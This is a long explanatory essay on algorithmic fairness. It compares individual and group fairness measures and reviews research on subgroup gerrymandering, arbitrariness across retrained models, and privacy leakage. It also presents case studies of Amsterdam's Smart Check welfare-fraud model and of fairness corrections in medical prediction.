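Dwork and colleagues proposed their definition because they thought demographic parity allowed outcomes that were "blatantly unfair" to individuals. An employer that wants to discriminate can interview enough minority candidates to satisfy parity but deliberately choose weak ones, then cite their failure as a reason to stop interviewing minority candidates. Unfair outcomes can also occur without malice. If the most talented students in one community go into engineering and those in another go into finance, an employer unaware of this that recruits finance students from both at equal rates will get the weaker students from the first.

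Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products to users. They point out in *Stairway to Fairness* that earlier studies measured group and individual fairness in different ways, so the two could not be compared properly. Using measures that apply to both, they found in eight runs across three datasets that recommendations could be highly fair to groups but very unfair to individuals.

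Individual fairness guarantees approximate parity when the groups are similar. Dwork and colleagues proved this in terms of the earthmover distance. If each group is pictured as a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of applicant, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the distance equals the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair system can produce.

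In the lending example, 40% of A and 20% of B are in the top band, 30% of each group is in the middle, and 30% of A and 50% of B are at the bottom. Turning A's distribution into B's means moving 20% of the group from the top band to the bottom, a distance of 0.6. The earthmover distance is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so under individual fairness the groups' selection rates can differ by at most 12 points. With loan chances of 60%, 40% and 0%, the lender selects 36% of A and 24% of B, a gap of exactly 12 points. If both groups had the same mix of scores, the earthmover distance would be zero and individual fairness would guarantee parity.

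When the groups differ, an institution that wants parity has to give up some individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues suggest giving it up only between groups. Their method matches members of the disadvantaged group as closely as possible with members of the other group and treats each person like their matches. Parity then holds approximately, and similar people within each group still get similar treatment. The matching also makes it harder to pick weak candidates on purpose, since it tends to pair people of similar merit. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes the same relaxation as a way to combine parity with individual fairness within each group, even when the groups' characteristics differ greatly.

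Someone also has to decide which facts a system may use. *FairBED* (2026), which builds fairness into the design of experiments, shows that if decisions depend only on a permitted set of facts, people who share those facts get the same decision whatever their group. Any gap between groups then comes from differences in the permitted facts. Permitting more facts tailors decisions more closely to each person, but it also lets any disparities in those facts affect the decisions.

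### Who decides which people are alike

Small changes to the distance have large effects in this approach. Suppose a regulator decides that the bottom band is so risky that its distance from each of the other two should be 1. The applicants have not changed, but the lender's original policy is now individually fair and earns 480 again, and the permitted gap between A and B rises from 12 points to 20.

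Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They note that many institutions already use something similar, such as credit scores or the formulas colleges use to combine grades and test results. Later researchers have tried to learn distances from data or from people's judgments.

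*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that individual fairness can itself be gerrymandered when a system predicts scores, and argues that the requirement is very weak for some choices of distance. Even a good distance may not be enough if people want different things. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) shows that requiring similar outcomes can give the people it is meant to protect outcomes they like less. For example, if two equally creditworthy applicants want different kinds of loan, giving both the same chance of each kind may leave both with a kind they didn't want.

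These difficulties have limited the use of individual fairness. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, real deployments use it less than group measures. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 56 of 95 research papers that focused on group fairness and 36 that explored individual fairness. The mapping suggests that group fairness may get more attention because of its link to systemic discrimination, and describes it as easier to measure and act on.

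An advantage of individual fairness is that a violation can be proved with little evidence. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, by Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, argues that any violation should produce finite evidence of unfairness. Under the Lipschitz definition, two people are enough to prove one if they know the distance between them and each person's chance of acceptance, but a refused applicant often knows neither.

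### Fair to each attribute, unfair to their combinations

The lender could also discriminate by sex within A, because it chooses which 200 people to refuse. Suppose A's middle band contains 150 men and 150 women. The lender could refuse all the women and 50 of the men without changing its earnings or the gap between A and B. A parity requirement for sex would restrict this choice, but checking race and sex separately would still leave their combinations unchecked.

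*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a population split evenly by race and gender, from which a system selects only black men and white women.

| Selected | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can meet demographic parity for race and for gender while selecting no black women and no white men. This example shows that the two constraints allow a gap between combined groups, but not that enforcing them causes one. The gap would be a side effect only if it were smaller without the constraints. Common corrections appear to at least leave such gaps in place. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which systems corrected by reweighting, post-processing and other common methods often met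 the requirement for each attribute but substantially violated it for combinations of attributes.

Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations and 18 define more than 262,000. Requiring fairness for every possible set of people would also be pointless, because any imperfect system is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the check to subgroups that fairly simple rules can describe.

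Computing time is a bigger problem than data. To find a badly treated subgroup, an auditor can try to predict the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. If a simple rule predicts who gets refused, that rule describes the subgroup. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as finding a rule that fits noisy labels, a well-known learning problem that any fast method is unlikely to solve in every case. But ordinary learning programs often do well enough in practice to serve as auditors.

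To train a fairer system, Kearns and colleagues build on the penalty method of Agarwal and colleagues. In each round, an auditing program finds the subgroup with the worst violation, and the penalty then applies to that subgroup.

They tested this on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which would be in the top 30% for violent crime. The subgroups were defined by 18 attributes, most of them about race. Always predicting "low crime" would be wrong about 30% of the time. Their classifiers ranged from about 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to about 21% error with no unfairness, so removing that unfairness meant misclassifying roughly 180 more communities. Unfairness here is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the subgroup's size, so a value of 0.025 could mean a 50-point gap for a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up 5% of the total. The classifiers were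 tested on the same records used to train them, and the records describe communities instead of individual people. The results therefore show that the method can work but give little indication of how much accuracy it would lose in lending or hiring.

### Equally good models that disagree about the same person

In the lending example, the arbitrary choice among A's middle band was easy to see because the 300 people were identical. With real data, the choice can happen during training, where it is harder to see. Many training programs make random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed. Changing the seed can produce a model that has the same accuracy and fairness score but makes different decisions about many individuals.

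Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, tested whether fairness constraints make individual predictions depend more on the random seed. They trained ten models to predict the performance of American high-school students, changing only the seed, and the models mostly agreed. After they applied a method that narrows the gap in error rates between groups, about half the students still got consistent predictions, but for 20% the prediction was close to a coin flip, depending on the seed.

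A similar pattern appeared in 50,000 records from ENEM, the Brazilian college entrance exam. The constraints cut the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But with two of the methods, scores for about half the students varied much more from one model to the next than they had without the constraints, while scores for the other half became more stable. A third method gave models that agreed on 90% of the students, so a constraint does not always make scores more arbitrary. In the high-school data, models with strict and loose limits were about equally arbitrary.

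Adding a fairness constraint can increase disagreement between acceptable models, even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues explain why with a small example. A classifier has a single threshold, and without a constraint the best threshold is 0, where the gap between groups is 0.15. An engineer then limits the gap to 0.1. This rules out 0 but allows two other thresholds, which are as accurate and as fair as each other. People who fall between them get a different decision depending on which one the engineer happens to pick.

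Matching fairness scores also don't usefully limit how much models disagree about individuals. Suppose ten models each misclassify 10% of every group, and no two misclassify the same person. All ten are equally accurate for every group, but every person is misclassified by one of them.

In *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023), Krco, Laugel and colleagues studied the people who received a different decision when a fairer model replaced the original. They compared several correction methods on five datasets, adjusting the methods to similar accuracy and fairness. Of the people whose decision at least one method changed, fewer than 9% had it changed by every method. The researchers also ran each method ten times. The table shows their results for demographic parity on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income from census records.

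| Method | Decisions changed, on average | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each group | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reversing the least certain decisions | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Training against a program that tries to guess the group | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Re-encoding the data to hide the group | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| The penalty method of Agarwal and colleagues | 18.9% | 0.06% |

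The last method draws a classifier at random for each decision, which may explain why it hardly ever changed decisions about the same people in every run. On the COMPAS data, however, about 30% of decisions changed in all ten runs. A stable method can still be unfair, since it can pick out the same people every time for no good reason. But if a method is unstable, it is very hard to give a refused person any explanation beyond chance.

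Krco and colleagues argue that choosing blindly among such models is itself unfair. As in the lending example, two models may have the same fairness score even though one closes the gap by refusing more people and the other by accepting more. A developer who compares them can choose the one that does not level down.

Decisions can be arbitrary even without a fairness constraint. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), by Cooper and colleagues, introduces a measure called self-consistency, which is high when models trained on different samples of the same data agree about a person. Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), reports that for some people the predictions vary so much that the decision is effectively arbitrary. An auditor therefore has to measure disagreement before and after adding a constraint, as Long and colleagues did, to know how much of it the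 constraint caused.

Both groups of researchers propose combining models. Long and colleagues average the scores of many models, and they prove that the chance of two such averages differing much for a given person falls exponentially as the number of models grows. On the Brazilian data, averaging 30 models brought the variation back to the level of uncorrected models. The fairness gap stayed low, although this isn't mathematically guaranteed, and training 30 copies of a large model would be expensive. Cooper's method gives no decision when the models disagree too much. Someone else must then decide those cases, and a human reviewer may also be arbitrary.

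### Revealing who was in the training data

Group constraints can also reduce individuals' privacy. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) examines membership inference, an attack used to determine whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If all the records came from patients at a cancer clinic, a successful attack would reveal a diagnosis. Models trained under group constraints such as equalised odds leaked more of this information, and the increase was significant for disadvantaged subgroups, the people the constraints were meant to help. These subgroups lost more privacy when the training data was more biased.

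*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the leak to memorisation. A constrained model has to perform equally well for each group, and it can do so by memorising the disadvantaged group's records instead of learning a general pattern. Models tend to respond more confidently to records they have memorised, and an attacker can look for that confidence. Stricter constraints increased the risk. The article also cites a proof that in some cases no training method can both satisfy a group constraint exactly and provide differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what a program releases.

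Individual fairness has a closer mathematical relationship with privacy. Dwork and colleagues point out that their condition generalises differential privacy, in which x and y are databases instead of people and the distance between them depends on how many records differ. An individually fair lender does not necessarily protect its applicants' privacy, because its distance measure compares applicants, not training sets.

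### Whether the two kinds of fairness really conflict

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Reuben Binns (2019) argues that the two kinds of fairness only appear to conflict. He thinks the real conflict is between people's assumptions about why groups differ. Each assumption supports both group and individual measures.

| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
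|---|---|---|
| Mostly personal choices | Distance based on raw scores | Calibration |
| Mostly unjust conditions | Distance based on adjusted scores | Demographic parity |

The individual and group measures conflict when someone takes them from different rows. Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test. It can then treat a score of 1500 from that group as equivalent to 1600 from another. An applicant with 1550 who loses a place to someone with 1500 can dispute the college's view of the adversity but can't say that the college applied it inconsistently. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested adjusting the distance in this way. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a formal framework for defining fairness measures, also presents the two kinds of measure as complementary and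 defines one of each in a small loan example.

Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in the sense that some legal philosophers think justice requires, which is judging each case on its own facts, including facts that no general rule anticipated. An individually fair system still predicts what a person will do from the behaviour of others with similar features, so it too judges people by a group, though a narrower one.

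The argument justifies unequal treatment between groups better than it justifies arbitrary treatment within one. If injustice has lowered B's scores, an applicant in A with a score of 60% may not be like an applicant in B with the same score. But adjusting for that injustice does not distinguish the 100 people in A who got loans from the 200 who did not. An adjustment based on group averages can also be wrong about individuals, such as someone in B who faced little adversity or someone in A who faced a great deal.

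In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Will Fleisher (2021) accepts that treating similar people similarly often matters, but rejects it as a definition of fairness. The paper begins with a system that rejects every college applicant. This system treats similar people alike, yet good students have reason to complain. The invented lender could also satisfy both individual fairness and demographic parity by refusing all 2,000 applicants, so combining the two does not prevent levelling down.

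The next objection is that if a program learns the distance from human judges who share a bias, averaging over more judges will cancel their random mistakes but not the bias. Fleisher suggests checking the results with group measures, which can reveal a pattern that no single comparison shows.

Fleisher also argues that the definition is circular. One university's system favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for unequal access to preparation. Each could choose a distance between applicants that makes its policy individually fair. People can only judge one policy worse if they already have a view about which uses of race are fair, and the definition was supposed to supply that view. A defender can reply that the formula still helps people apply their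 existing moral judgments consistently, and Fleisher finds this reply promising for tasks where a coherent distance exists.

For some tasks, Fleisher doubts that a suitable similarity metric exists. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for a charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then raises her test score from 1300 to 1320, and the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, Bridget's distance must equal Claire's both before and after the improvement. But the improvement brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no distances can meet both conditions. The example assumes that distance from an ideal student can represent merit. Dwork and colleagues distinguish similarity from quality, and two applicants can be equally good without being alike, so the objection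 is strongest where an institution uses one score to measure both.

Both philosophers still want fairness to be measured. Fleisher treats a violation of individual fairness as evidence that something is wrong and recommends using individual fairness together with group measures. Binns wants decision-makers to investigate what caused a gap before they choose a measure. In his example, a bank's records show that women repay less often than men. The bank finds two likely causes: clerks were more lenient about men's repayment deadlines, and more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. Binns thinks either demographic parity or an adjusted distance between applicants could be justified if the bank considers these conditions unjust.

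But the two causes call for different corrections. If clerks recorded women's late payments more strictly than men's, the records understate how reliable the women were, and correcting the records makes the score more accurate. Unpredictable expenses may be unjust, but they do make default more likely, so a bank that ignores them will lose money on some loans and leave some women with debts they cannot repay. Past injustice can still be a reason to accept those harms and lend to more people in B, but not to refuse 200 people in A when nobody in B gets a loan as a result.

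## Amsterdam's welfare checks: a corrected bias that reappeared in reverse

Amsterdam corrected a classifier for bias and then used it on people applying for welfare, whereas the lending example is invented and researchers tested their corrections to COMPAS-style scores on old records. In testing, Amsterdam's correction nearly closed the gap the city had chosen to measure but widened two others. In live use in 2023, the model was biased against Dutch applicants and women, the opposite of what the first tests had found.

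The city called the model Smart Check. The most detailed audit is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and documents through a public records request.

### Aims and design

Amsterdam's caseworkers check every welfare application for irregularities and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and make the screening less biased than its caseworkers were. It expected to save €2.4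 million a year.

Officials had good reason to worry about bias. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution from each feature and largely adds these up, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city made the model attribute-blind by leaving out gender, nationality and age, and also avoided features such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an official entry on the system, one employee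 would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled some of these cases "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation, so any bias in their judgments could pass into the model. Over half the training cases had this label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

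That difference changes the meaning of a score. Suppose half the training cases merited investigation, and someone's features gave a score of 0.56, or odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applicants merit investigation, the same features give odds of 1.27 × 7/93, which is a chance of about 9%. A threshold that seems to require a better-than-even chance would then flag people with a chance of about one in eleven. (The calculation assumes that only the mix of cases changes, and the caseworkers' 7% is a rough guide to the true share.)

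### One model judged by four measures

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its own developers, separates models that offer help from models that lead to punishment. For models that lead to punishment, the handbook advises developers to look at false positives, the innocent people the model picks out. It gives three ways to measure them: as a share of everyone in the group, of everyone flagged, or of everyone innocent.

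For Smart Check, the city chose the first, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. They rejected the second, the false discovery rate, because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. Lighthouse published these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
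|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures. The reverse was true on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but the figure was 70% when counting only innocent applicants.

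Dividing the third row by the fourth gives the share of each group that was not worth investigating, which is 53% for Dutch and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by that figure, so it makes errors look rarer in a group with a smaller proportion of innocent people. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, it would have met the city's standard exactly but still flagged 34% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26% of innocent Dutch ones.

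These base rates also come from the judgments of city staff. If investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of those counted as correctly flagged were innocent, and the last three rows understate the harm to them.

### Reweighting by nationality

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found the opposite bias, against Dutch nationals and women.

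The developers corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse describes how they reweighted the training data:

1. They divided the cases into four sets, by Western or non-Western nationality and by whether the case had the "investigation-worthy" label.
2. Among cases with the label, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less.
3. Among cases without it, they gave Western applicants less weight and non-Western applicants more.
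4. They trained the model again on the weighted cases.

The handbook recommends the reweighting method of Kamiran and Calders. Suppose the data held 1,000 Western applicants, 47% of them worth investigating, and 1,000 non-Western applicants, 60% of them worth investigating. Dividing the overall share, 53.5%, by each group's share gives the weights.

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
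|---|---|---|
| Western | 53.5/47 = 1.14 | 46.5/53 = 0.88 |
| Non-Western | 53.5/60 = 0.89 | 46.5/40 = 1.16 |

With these weights, 53.5% of each group counts as worth investigating, so nationality no longer helps to predict the label. A feature that had raised scores mainly because it was common among non-Western applicants becomes weaker evidence. Because the retrained model still doesn't use nationality as an input, the correction also changes the scores of Western applicants who share such features.

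### What improved in testing and what got worse

After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, as the city had wanted, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had also closed. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. In its register entry, written before the pilot results, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, although men remained at a disadvantage.

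Lighthouse found that two other gaps had widened. The first was in the false positive rate, which was already higher for full-time parents than for people without children in the original model. Reweighting increased the difference. The city had not noticed because it did not include whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. The gap probably widened through shared features. If parents resemble Western applicants more than non-Western applicants on some of the model's 15 features, a correction that gives those features more weight will raise parents' scores too.

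The second was the gap in false discovery rates. The original model's flags were already wrong more often for Dutch applicants, and the reweighting substantially widened this difference. When the true rates differ between groups, the theorems that came out of the COMPAS dispute rule out equality on every measure at once, but they allow narrowing one gap without widening another. Lighthouse's claim that such a trade-off is mathematically guaranteed is therefore too strong. Cancelling a little over a fifth of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random as in the COMPAS example, would have equalised the false positive share and reduced the gap in flagging from 18 points to under 7, while leaving the false discovery rates unchanged.

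But the model would then catch only 46% of the non-Dutch applications that merited investigation, down from 59%. A retrained model tends to drop its least certain flags on one group and add uncertain ones on the other. This loses fewer correct flags, but it makes flags more reliable for the first group and less reliable for the second, which fits what Lighthouse found.

The weights were the only deliberate change between the two models, so the test results are good evidence that the reweighting caused both side effects, though the exact size of the effects is less certain. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse wrote the tests, city staff ran them, and Lighthouse received only totals for each group. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to Lighthouse's knowledge. Lighthouse had to trust the city's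 numbers, though it saw no sign of tampering and the numbers largely matched internal reports. A bigger problem was that the city could not recreate its original division of the data into training and test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain, although they pointed the same way.

The totals covered eight traits one at a time, such as gender, Dutch citizenship and being under 30, so nobody could use them to check a combination such as non-Dutch women. Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials that reweighting might help people with a migration background overall while the model still discriminated against women among them. Kearns and colleagues showed the same weakness in parity for single attributes, and the handbook also warns developers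 about it.

### The pilot

The city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 applications between April and August 2023. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse also found that the model mostly led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and that it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

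The City of Amsterdam gave a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which left the city without a direct comparison. If so, both accounts compare the model with caseworkers' earlier results for other applicants.

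Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low because many more of the training cases than of the real applicants had merited investigation. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags. Neither Lighthouse nor the city established why the bias changed direction.

The reweighting can't fully explain the bias in the pilot, because the same reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost equally in testing. Something else must have contributed, such as differences in the applicants or in how staff judged them, or chance. The results for gender support this. The city never corrected for gender, and the reweighted model still put men at a disadvantage in testing, but it put women at a disadvantage in the pilot.

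The reweighting may still have contributed, for example by making the model rely on patterns that didn't hold for new applicants. To find out, the city would have to compare the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications. Lighthouse compared the reweighted model on pilot applications with the original model on earlier ones, so both the model and the applicants differed.

Staff judgments could also have produced the pattern, though nobody has tested this. City employees decided which flags were mistaken, both in the pilot and in the earlier check on caseworkers, and both times the errors fell more on Dutch nationals and women. If employees were quicker to clear people in those groups, any screening process would seem to flag them wrongly more often.

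The gap between women and men could also be due to chance, because the pilot was small. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would then mean about 146 wrongly flagged women and 120 men. If the model treated the sexes equally, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in 13. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men instead, the same relative gap would occur by chance only about one time in 200. So the city's verdict of "inconclusive" is compatible with Lighthouse's finding that the measured gaps had reversed.

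### Should the city have tried at all?

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed the model before anyone knew how it would perform. It heard the plan in late 2021 and asked the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. It also objected to treating age as a risk factor. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. The council's figure covers only fraud, while Smart Check also looked for applications with serious errors, but the privacy objection doesn't depend on the exact number.

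De Zwart opposed the project for a different reason. In November 2023 he advised the city to end it because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. He thought no technical adjustment could remove the problem, because the city was judging people by the past behaviour of others.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, had made preventing discrimination a condition of the project, and he stopped the project in late November 2023. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy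 Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that by stopping it, the city had in effect decided to go back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the old process discriminatory, but she still opposed the model.

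Berkers and Chen are right that the model should be compared with caseworkers. But that supports using the model only if it does better than caseworkers, and the pilot gave no clear evidence that it did. The city could also have spent the money differently. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

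### Whether other corrections hold up on new data

Amsterdam is one case with one method. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a different correction, post-processing with a separate threshold for each group, in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Narla used the Fairlearn software library and tested two or three kinds of model in each evaluation, for 21 combinations in all.

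The correction was meant to produce demographic parity. It narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap was above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points. Those three increases were small, from 0.1 to 2.2 points, and two of them came from farm loans, where the groups were types of business. Two evaluations used the same law school data, and counting that data once changes the 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept.

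All five failures among the high-gap cases depended on how Narla had measured the gap or set the thresholds. The gap was the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates among all groups, however small. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a few decisions could determine the result. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases.

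The remaining failure came from choosing thresholds on the same records that had trained the model. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can fit its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on those records are a poor guide to its scores on new people. When Narla chose new thresholds using records kept out of training, the correction worked. The same change also fixed a failure in the health data, where the original gap was moderate.

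| Data and model | Gap before and after, first test | Gap before and after, rechecked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 | Small groups left out |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 | Small groups left out |
| Student results, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 | Thresholds set on separate records |
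| Health survey, random forest | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.086 → 0.037 | Thresholds set on separate records |

A correction can meet its fairness target and still treat people worse. In data from Lending Club, an online lender, one model predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. The correction brought this ratio to 0.97, close to parity. But the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the actual default rate, whereas the original had predicted it for under 4% of borrowers. The fairness correction may not explain all of this increase, because the corrected model, unlike the original, also had to balance accuracy on defaulters and non-defaulters.

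The rechecks show that small groups or poorly chosen test records can easily make a correction appear to fail or succeed. Narla's results don't explain Amsterdam's reversal, though, because the city changed the training data rather than the thresholds, and Narla tested on existing datasets rather than new applicants.

Narla recommends checking the gap repeatedly once a system is in use, with a monitor that adds up small excesses over a limit until they trigger an alert. In simulated tests, the monitor quickly flagged nine of the 21 corrected models because their gaps had never fallen below 10 points. Such a monitor covers only the groups its operator chooses to track, and Amsterdam's bias analysis had left out parents.

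## Medical prediction: closing a gap by making groups worse off

Researchers who trained medical models to treat groups equally often closed the gaps by making the models worse for everyone. A hospital using such a model would make more mistakes in every group, including the one the correction was meant to help. The evidence comes from tests on stored images and records, not from use in clinics.

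### Chest X-rays

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to recognise a fracture, a collapsed lung, or "No Finding", which means no sign of any disease. They used two public collections of images, MIMIC-CXR (376,206 images of 65,152 patients in Boston) and CheXpert (222,792 images of 64,427 patients at Stanford). They compared patients by sex, four age bands, and race or ethnicity (white, black and other).

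The uncorrected networks performed unequally across groups. At a fixed threshold, the Boston "No Finding" network wrongly cleared ill black patients more often than ill white patients, but it also correctly cleared healthy black patients more often. Zhang and colleagues measured its overall ability to tell healthy from ill patients by the AUC, which did not differ significantly between the two groups. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen healthy patient a higher "No Finding" score than a randomly chosen ill one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The largest AUC gaps were between age groups, with much worse results for older patients.

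Three of the methods aimed to produce equalised odds by adding a penalty, weighted by λ, to the training objective for differences between the groups' scores. One penalised differences in average scores, and another penalised differences in the full distribution of scores. The third trained a second network to predict a patient's group from the score, and rewarded the first network when the prediction was wrong. All three compared the groups separately for ill and healthy patients. At λ = 0, they were the same as ordinary training on data in which every group appeared equally often. The researchers then raised λ step by step.

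At high values of λ, all three methods achieved equalised odds between ethnic groups, but raising λ brought no real gain to any group. Whenever a network correctly cleared more healthy patients, it also wrongly cleared more ill ones. At the values of λ that closed the gaps, the AUC fell sharply and calibration became much worse. When the researchers instead chose λ by how well the network performed for its worst-off group, they selected small penalties that left the gaps open.

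*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) describes a trivial method with the same effect. Suppose a model is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B. Replacing half its predictions with coin tosses lowers its accuracy to 70% and 65%, which halves the gap. Replacing all of them removes the gap and makes the model useless. Ferrante and Echeveste therefore ask researchers to report each group's performance as well as the gap, and to check that a correction does better than coin tosses.

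Zhang and colleagues also tested three methods that aim to improve results for the worst-off group by giving more weight to groups or patients the network handles badly. None did better than balancing the number of training images from each group.

### Hospital records

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) had earlier reported the same pattern in written records. The researchers used data on 198,644 patients at Stanford, 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston and about 8.1 million people in an American insurance database to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of at least a week and readmission within 30 days. They tried six penalties at ten strengths on each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute (race, sex or age). The penalties almost always made predictions worse within groups,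 on several measures of performance.

One of their models predicted readmission at Stanford. Before any correction, its AUC was 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.66 for black patients. Its risk estimates were nearly calibrated for each of these groups, but the model was worse at predicting which black patients would be readmitted. Penalising differences in scores gives the model no new information about those patients.

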